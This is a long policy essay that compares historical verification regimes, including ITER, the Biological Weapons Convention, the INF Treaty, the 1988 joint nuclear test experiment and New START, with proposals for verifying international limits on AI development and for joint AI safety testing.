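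Russia was a founding member of ITER, and its specialists make essential parts, including switchgear, conductors and the systems that protect the reactor's magnets. According to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, Dan Jørgensen, the EU energy commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that a state could leave only by its own choice. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), Teodorescu Måwe, one of those members, found Russia's continued membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would put the whole project at risk.

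Cooperation with Russia has even grown in some areas. In June 2026, ITER's Director-General signed an agreement in Saint Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian research centre, on joint research and training (ITER, 2026).

Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, calls the belief that large-scale science can stay outside politics an illusion. Her criticism has some force, because Rosatom, the state company whose Glazov site makes superconductors for ITER, also supplies conventional military technology for the war, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*. But Russia has kept delivering its parts for ITER, and the objection to its membership concerns its actions elsewhere, which the ITER agreement was never meant to regulate.

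The form of the contributions accounted for much of the difference. If a partner that contributes cash leaves, the others can cover its share by paying more. A partner that makes specialised components is much harder to replace, especially halfway through construction. In-kind contributions therefore help hold a project together in a crisis, but they also make it difficult to remove a partner whose conduct the others find unacceptable.

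### What partners lose when a project breaks up

If ITER collapsed, Europe would lose the most. It would have an unfinished reactor on its territory and a bill of up to €25.8 billion, much of which it has already paid. Each of the other members would lose roughly a fifth as much. All of them would keep their factories, trained engineers and the results so far, and could continue their own fusion research.

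The partners would also have some warning if a member left. A withdrawal from ITER takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, so the others have at least a year to find money or a new supplier. Parties to an agreement to abstain would get no such notice if one of them secretly broke it.

A partner in a failed project loses its contribution and the benefits it hoped for. A state that falls behind in an arms race can lose far more than it has spent, because its rival may be able to threaten or attack it.

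The comparison with CERN and ITER holds only if the project produces nothing that one partner could use against the others. If several states together built the world's most capable AI model, the host could seize it when the partnership ended. The others would then lose their investment and fall behind in the race, which is a serious problem for proposals to copy CERN for AI.

### How far AI safety research resembles them

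Neither CERN nor ITER had much immediate military value, so members could share their work without arming a rival. This is only partly true of AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training models on human feedback, a common safety technique, also makes them perform better. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involve information that governments want to keep secret. A hostile partner could also hide a backdoor in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

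CERN and ITER also cost more than any member wanted to pay alone. Most AI safety research is much cheaper, and governments and companies that can afford to train frontier models can usually afford to study their safety. Sharing costs therefore gives states less reason to keep cooperating on AI safety when relations are bad. Access to one another's models and mutual trust in the results may matter more. Even at ITER, cost is becoming a weaker reason to cooperate, since investors have put €11.5 billion into fusion start-ups worldwide, according to an EU commissioner whom Feore quotes.

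All the members of CERN and ITER could use the projects' results. AI safety research is also well suited to sharing, because every state benefits if its rivals' models are less likely to get out of control. A government that finds a way to prevent such failures therefore has good reason to share it. It has less reason to share the results of tests on its own country's models, because those results may reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

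ITER also shows that members may become less willing to share as a technology approaches the market. During a visit to the site in September 2026, Jørgensen said the EU should be the first to commercialise fusion, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. AI is already on the market, so joint safety research would face this pressure from the start.

The partners would also have to work much faster than ITER. Fusion researchers can still use a reactor that is 19 years late, but a testing method that arrives two years late may apply to models that developers have already replaced. Small projects that produce results within months would therefore suit AI safety better than one large laboratory. Contributing money or computing time where they can would also help the partners avoid depending on a component that only one of them can supply.

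## The Biological Weapons Convention: restraint without verification

In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty against weapons that use germs or natural poisons. It came into force in March 1975 and now has 189 parties. The parties promise only to abstain, and no inspectors check whether they keep that promise. Members of CERN and ITER, by contrast, can check one another's contributions because the money and parts arrive in one place.

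### What the convention forbids

*Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), sets out the treaty's main duties. Each state agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. It must destroy any it has or convert them to peaceful use, must not help anyone else get them, and must enforce the ban on its own territory.

Whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine or test protective equipment, but not to fill a bomb. The convention sets no numerical limit on stocks, so an inspector would have to judge what the staff intended to do with the bacteria.

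The treaty has no inspection system, partly because British officials, who wrote the first draft, doubted that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful work from military work. The Soviet Union had also long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments thought biological weapons mattered little compared with nuclear ones, and Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, blames this attitude for their neglect of biological weapons over the next two decades.

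A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. All parties have promised to cooperate with such an investigation, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself, as Russia could today. Since the 1980s the parties have also exchanged voluntary declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks these declarations.

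### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that by the late 1960s the programme was making so little progress that military leaders considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, then persuaded the government that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons. Several scientists from the programme later said he mainly wanted influence and research money. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the government chose to build a far larger programme, so it had already decided to break the convention when it signed.

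Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology and medicine. Davis puts its size at 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with perhaps another 15,000 in the defence ministry's own laboratories. Some of the sites were only workshops, garages or cover operations. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites a lower estimate of at least 47 laboratories and test facilities and more than 40,000 workers, about 9,000 of them scientists. According to Davis, at least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of germs for weapons.

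Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet scientists that it continued in secret. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had encouraged this suspicion. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied that a clandestine programme existed. The book calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

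Inspections could have helped the Americans prove that they had stopped, though this might not have changed the Soviet decision. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme had ended. Ovchinnikov would have wanted money for his research whether or not the Americans could prove it.

### How long the breach stayed hidden

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

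American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Soviet government refused to discuss the outbreak in detail, calling it an internal public health matter outside its duty to consult under the convention. It then moved production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where it continued.

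Much firmer evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the West. According to FAS, he described a programme ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated. British and American experts secretly visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

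| Event | Date | Time since the convention came into force |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax escapes at Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | 4 years |
| First Biopreparat defector | 1989 | 14 years |
| First Western visit to Biopreparat | January 1991 | Almost 16 years |
| Yeltsin's admission | 1992 | 17 years |

By a rough estimate, this record falls short of Gan's threshold for deterring a breakout from an AI pause, which is a 32% chance of detection within 12 months. One discovery in 14 years is a rate of about 0.006 a month, which gives a 7% chance of discovery in any 12 months. If Sverdlovsk counts as the first discovery, the rate is about 0.02 a month and the chance is 22%, which is still too low. A single case cannot establish a rate. The convention's own procedures produced neither discovery.

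Outsiders still cannot be sure that the breach has ended. Western experts have never seen inside the Russian defence ministry's main biological institutes, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say that Russia may have kept parts of an offensive programme.

### The attempt to add inspections

In 1991 the parties asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures. In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to strengthen the convention. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had a 218-page draft. It would have required states to declare certain facilities, admit inspectors for regular visits and accept investigations when another party suspected a breach.

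The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that no changes could make the approach work. His argument is probably the best-known official case that some bans cannot be verified.

Mahley began with the number of sites. Almost any biological laboratory of reasonable size could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. They opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate. The Chemical Weapons Convention is easier to verify because the ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. States can declare all of these plants, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself.

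The draft protocol would have required states to declare only some of their biological facilities, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Mahley gave no figures, but suppose states had declared a tenth of their relevant sites and inspectors had visited a tenth of the declared sites each year. A secret programme at a randomly chosen relevant site would then have had a 1% chance of a visit in any given year. A violator could have lowered the odds by choosing a kind of site that it did not have to declare. Mahley also expected most visits to be in countries unlikely to be cheating.

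Inspectors might find nothing even if they visited the right building. Before the decision, an American official had warned that violators could clean up before inspectors arrived or pass off what remained as legitimate research, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. A report of no violations could then create false confidence in a state that was breaking the ban.

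Mahley also worried that inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. A factory's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it had the most military information to protect. Companies could restrict what inspectors saw, but this might make an innocent firm look guilty.

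Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Supporters of the protocol wanted any government considering a secret programme to be less certain that it could hide one, which did not require inspectors to catch every violator. Mahley objected that inspections would not give useful, accurate or complete information, but deterrence can work with much less, as Gan's threshold shows.

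Random visits would have fallen far short of that threshold, so the protocol's value depended mainly on investigations of suspected breaches. These might have helped at Sverdlovsk, where American officials already suspected a particular facility. A right to inspect it would have forced the Soviet government to admit inspectors or openly refuse. Cleaning up would also have been harder than the American official suggested. Even after the KGB had destroyed records, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) traced the outbreak to the plant by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind. But this was possible only because an accident had made people ill, and a programme without such an accident would give investigators much less to work with.

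The UN inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted. They uncovered a great deal about a programme that Iraq said had made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin and 84,250 litres of anthrax spores. But Davis wrote in 1999 that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons, although by Coe and Vaynman's account it had suspended its programmes three years earlier. Mahley was therefore right that even very intrusive inspections can leave the main question unanswered.

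The protocol might have failed even without the American decision. Some governments wanted it to end richer countries' controls on exports of biological equipment, and the United States refused to accept that demand.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on about 93.5% of the draft text by the end of their August meeting. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States questioned wording about whether verification measures could be legally binding.

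The draft's main proposal on verification is another working group to discuss possible measures, and it would not create an inspectorate. Even the group's agenda was still in dispute in August. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that delegates were also still arguing over export controls.

The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to last five days. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group will report to a review conference in 2027. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference fears that the parties will have to start again if the group cannot agree.

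### What the convention achieves without inspectors

Nixon ended the American programme more than two years before the United States signed the convention, without waiting for other countries to stop theirs. He was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Davis says that the programme had succeeded, although the decision to end it is often attributed to the weapons' lack of military value. The armed forces had accepted seven germs or toxins for use and could produce 650 tons of them a month.

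The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk or Yeltsin's admission. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it gave up little by abstaining, even when its main rival cheated. This resembles the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where a state prefers to pause whatever the other does.

Most parties also appear to comply, although nobody can be sure. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The lack of military demand probably also helped. The ban also made cheating less convenient. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet biological programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and it was kept even from many senior officers.

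But an unverified ban can also make other governments less watchful. Davis describes how Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost technical experts after 1972. In 1979, even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". The convention gave states that complied a reason to stop looking for violations, but no other way to detect them.

### Which limits on AI would be as hard to check

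Some AI research would be hard to inspect for the same reasons as biology. An experiment that tests whether a model can help design a weapon may use the same data and methods as one that trains it to do so. Researchers can also modify an existing model, or look for more efficient training methods, on a small group of chips in an ordinary building. To enforce a treaty that banned research with a dangerous purpose, inspectors would have to judge intentions at thousands of possible sites.

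Training a frontier model is closer to the chemical case. It needs thousands of advanced chips in a large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. A compute cap also sets a numerical limit, so inspectors would have to measure how much computing a developer had done, whatever its purpose. They would still need a way to see how a data centre was using its chips.

This advantage may not last. If developers need less and less compute to reach a dangerous level of capability, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn they might, a cap will have to cover smaller and smaller sites. A limit on large training runs could be verifiable even if a ban on the research that makes small runs more powerful is not.

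The American experience after 1969 also suggests that a government may struggle to convince its rivals that it has stopped a programme. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities. Private companies control most frontier AI, so a state would prove very little by closing its government laboratories. Each side would need access to the data centres of the other's companies.

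The Soviet Union hid its main biological weapons programme for 14 years without gaining a decisive advantage, because its rivals could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. In Gan's example, a country that broke out of an AI pause would catch up with the leader within a year.

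## US-Soviet nuclear limits and the 1988 joint experiment

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union had long refused to admit them. In December 1987 the Soviet government accepted American inspectors at its missile bases under a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. Eight months later, Soviet scientists went to Nevada to help measure an American nuclear explosion. The missile treaty was mutual restraint with close checking, while the measurement was a joint project meant to make another promise of restraint checkable.

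### What the INF Treaty banned and how each side checked

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

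About half the missiles on each side were in storage or otherwise not deployed, by the figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. A stored missile is easier to hide than one at a base, so each government had to tell the other how many it had and where they were. The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s, for example, its main missile of this type. Inspectors then checked the declarations in five ways:

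- In baseline inspections, they compared the first declarations with what they found at each site.
- In elimination inspections, they watched the other side destroy its missiles.
- In closeout inspections, they confirmed that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles.
- In short-notice inspections, they returned to listed sites to look for banned missiles. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year at first and ten a year by the end.
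- In portal monitoring, they lived beside a missile factory and checked what came out.

In the first three years, the American inspection agency sent out 129 inspection teams and 64 escort teams for eliminations alone, according to FAS. Both sides destroyed their last missiles in May 1991.

Portal monitoring was the most unusual part. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, while Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans chose Votkinsk because the plant had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that looked much like the SS-20 from the outside. The inspectors stayed at the gate, where they could check each departing missile without watching the staff build it. This eased the trade-off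 between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Inspectors also needed consent from countries that had not signed the treaty, because many of the missiles were on the territory of European allies, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. West Germany and several Eastern European states later scrapped short-range missiles of their own, but INF inspectors did not verify this. A limit on AI would raise the same problem of consent wherever American or Chinese companies train models in data centres abroad.

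### How the treaty ended

The inspection rights lasted 13 years. All inspections stopped on 1 June 2001, though the ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. After that, each side relied mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence.

The Obama administration began raising concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces the dispute that followed. In 2016 the United States called a meeting of the commission the treaty had set up for such complaints. In late 2017 it published the missile's Russian name, 9M729, and later reported that Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile. Russia repeatedly denied any violation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

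Inspections had served their intended purpose of confirming that 2,692 missiles were gone. Inspectors might not have found the 9M729 even if inspections had continued, because they could visit only the sites on the treaty's lists. American intelligence found the missile anyway. Unlike the Soviet biological programme, which stayed hidden for years, this breach was known to the United States, but it could not get Russia to reverse it.

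Inspectors could have provided evidence that both governments shared, as they did when a Soviet team watched an American missile burn. The accusation against Russia over the 9M729 rested on intelligence that Washington was reluctant to publish, so Russia could deny it more easily. But better evidence would not have forced Russia to give up a missile it wanted, and the United States had no obvious way to punish Russia except by leaving the treaty and building such missiles itself.

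### A limit the two sides could not agree how to measure

The joint experiment grew out of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the two leaders wanted something to show for their summit. The American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon first proposed 100. His defence secretary insisted on at least 150, which interfered less with the American weapons programme.

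The treaty's limit took effect only in April 1976, so each side had almost two years to test larger warheads. Neither ratified the treaty for another 14 years, though both said they were keeping to it. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals.

Nobody could hide an explosion of this size, because seismic stations all over the world would record it, but it was difficult to work out how large it had been. Seismologists calculated a magnitude from the first waves to arrive, using the formula m = log(A/T) + C, where A is the height of the largest wave, T is the time one wave takes to pass, and C corrects for distance. They then converted the magnitude into a yield, the energy of the explosion, by comparing it with earlier tests of known yield.

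Most of those earlier tests had taken place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites was cooler, so an explosion of the same size there produced a stronger signal. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the waves also travel well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

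In 1977 the American monitoring service's scientific panel agreed to correct for the difference, but by only about half as much as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. If the Soviet site strengthened signals as much as the Alaskan one did, half the correction would still leave yield estimates too high by a factor of √3.75, or about 1.9, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. A legal 80-kiloton test would then look like one of about 155 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, which van der Vink and Paine blame on the weak correction.

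The remaining uncertainty was random. American officials said that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have actually been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and was equally likely to measure 600 or above. By the same calculation, a 200-kiloton test had roughly one chance in five of appearing legal. A state that tested repeatedly at that size would soon have been caught, because random errors average out.

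Scientists could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within a factor of 1.5. Data from Soviet explosions of known size would have removed most of the bias. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and American senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

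### The experiment

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that measured the explosion from close up. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported the complaint that remote seismic methods were not accurate enough to verify compliance. For CORRTEX, engineers lowered an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield.

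American officials claimed an accuracy of 30% for this method, but that depended heavily on knowing the cable's distance from the explosive. The estimated yield varies roughly with the cube of that distance, so misjudging a ten-metre gap by one metre produces an error of about a third, or 50 kilotons near the limit. The estimate also depended on which part of the CORRTEX recording was used. For a 62-kiloton test in granite, one stretch gave an average of 110 kilotons and a shorter stretch gave 60. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods.

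In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva to help settle the argument. At the Washington summit that December the two governments agreed to design a joint test of the methods, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes a plan for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with each side taking its own measurements at both.

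Several dozen Soviet scientists attended the Nevada explosion on 17 August 1988. According to figures in *The Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method that the Americans considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department said that the test complied with the treaty. That was plausible, since a 30% margin of error covers the gap between 140 and 163. But American officials had treated similar readings from Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

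The Kazakhstan explosion followed on 14 September. The United States refused to publish the data from it, although the Soviet Union had given permission.

The results showed both sides that a reading slightly over the limit could come from a legal test, though they did not prove that CORRTEX was better. The teams had also shown that foreign technicians could work beside a live nuclear device under agreed rules, which negotiators could then write into a protocol. In February 1990 an American report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some violations. On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

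Participants on both sides thought the personal contact mattered most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had never worked together before the experiment, and they kept working together afterwards.

### How much the experiment achieved

The order of events matters for the choice between joint construction and mutual restraint. The two governments promised restraint in 1974, disagreed for years about how to check it, ran a joint project in 1988 and ratified the promise in 1990. The joint project gave them the way to check compliance that the promise had lacked. It required little trust at the start because it involved only two explosions, ended within nine months of the summit that approved it, and let each side decide what to show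 the other.

Van der Vink and Paine, by contrast, regard the argument about measurement as largely spurious, because the factor of two had been good enough for the Nixon and Ford administrations. In their account, officials who opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests used the dispute to delay one. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The method works only if the testing state announces the explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test. Time that negotiators spent on it would also delay a complete ban.

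The timing partly supports this account. The two countries conducted about 500 underground explosions between the treaty's effective date and its ratification, and improvements in missile accuracy had made large warheads less important. The joint experiment therefore helped to secure a limit that both sides were already keeping and that required little sacrifice. Relations had also improved so much by 1988 that they might have ratified the treaty without the experiment.

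Private scientists were meanwhile building seismic stations that could detect secret tests. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three around the Kazakhstan test site. A consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey then began a larger programme with the Academy, planning about 20 stations. This joint work also made restraint easier to check, and it was probably more useful than CORRTEX for a complete ban.

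The American government had passed up earlier chances to do the same. In 1979 it proposed a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the United States had tightened its controls on technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not send the equipment. American controls on advanced chips could similarly obstruct joint work on checking AI if that work required hardware China is not allowed to buy.

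### What has become of New START

New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how verified restraint can decay. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The two sides also exchanged data regularly and had a commission for resolving disputes.

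| Date | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspections | The COVID-19 pandemic, by mutual agreement |
| February 2023 | Russian data and notifications, then American ones | Russia suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine |
| February 2026 | The limits themselves | The treaty expired |

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally barred them, saying its inspectors could not get equal access to American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

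The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years. American reports found no large-scale Russian breach, although one said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment came from satellites and other intelligence. But satellites are much better at counting missile silos than the warheads inside a missile. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, three consecutive American reports could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

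In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister said the country would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Trump administration also wants limits on China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join negotiations while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

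At the end of September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the pledge useful but "woefully insufficient". As of December 2026 there is no treaty, and no inspections or negotiations are taking place.

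Either side could now expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The United States could load stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks and add warheads to its submarines over many months. If both countries used all their spare capacity, which the Federation of American Scientists considers highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

Russia stopped cooperating on nuclear inspections mainly because of the war in Ukraine, not because of nuclear weapons, and it has kept delivering parts to ITER throughout the war. A factory can go on making magnets while relations are bad, but admitting an adversary's officers to a missile base is much harder in wartime. Inspections are therefore likely to stop when each side trusts the other least.

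### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. The researchers who wrote them compare the two technologies because both have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also point out large differences. AI is software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development. Governments disagree about its dangers, whereas Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do.

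Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences because it gives researchers concepts such as deterrence, shows them what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failure was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think it did so because the plan looked like a way to preserve the American lead. China could make the same objection to a compute cap that froze its present gap with the United States.

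Hatz's case is weaker on practical questions. She included only works that used a nuclear example to make recommendations about AI, so writers who think there is little to learn are probably under-represented. Nuclear examples may offer warnings or new ideas even if AI is not much like nuclear weapons, but inspectors could use nuclear methods to check a limit on AI only if the things they would look for resemble missiles and explosions.

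The INF Treaty is encouraging in one respect, because inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could tell the legal missile made there from the illegal one made there earlier. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the treaty that AI agreements will need clear technical differences between permitted and forbidden systems. But a forbidden AI model is a file, which its developers can copy and send anywhere without passing a gate. The closest equivalent to a missile leaving Votkinsk is a chip leaving a factory. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, thinks AI verification could be about as manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but note that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect than uranium.

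The test ban is a less favourable comparison. Its negotiators had to settle only how large an explosion was, because seismic waves revealed that one had taken place. A training run produces no such signal, so inspectors would have to find it before they could measure it. A joint experiment could help with the measuring. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on verification. Each state could train a model with a known amount of compute while the other estimated that amount with its own instruments, and the two could then compare results. Such an experiment would do much less to help either side find an undeclared data centre.

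Timing is a further problem. The Soviet Union and the United States took 16 years after signing a limit to agree how to measure it, and they argued about one missile for six years. They could take that long because each could still destroy the other throughout. In Gan's example, an AI pause is worth keeping for only about 19 months, so governments would need working verification methods before they signed anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that if the United States ever puts human-level AI development under government control, it should set up a dedicated project to build such methods and seek foreign partners for the work. The seismologists also started early, putting instruments around the Soviet test site in 1986, four years before the Senate approved the limit.

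## Joint model testing by national AI safety institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and some pairs of institutes also test models together. The institutes have started comparing their measurements before any government has accepted a limit on AI models that depends on those measurements. They began at an earlier stage than American and Soviet scientists, who argued for years about how to measure the same explosion.

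### The network and its members

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The American standards organisation ANSI reported in *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) that the United States was the first chair. The network planned to work on AI-generated content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

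In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

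The network now aims to improve the science of testing and to help outside evaluators, whom businesses and governments rely on when deciding whether to adopt AI. It finished its first guide for them, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Guidance on testing AI agents is next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's purpose has changed less than its new name suggests, because the joint exercises were always mainly about methods.

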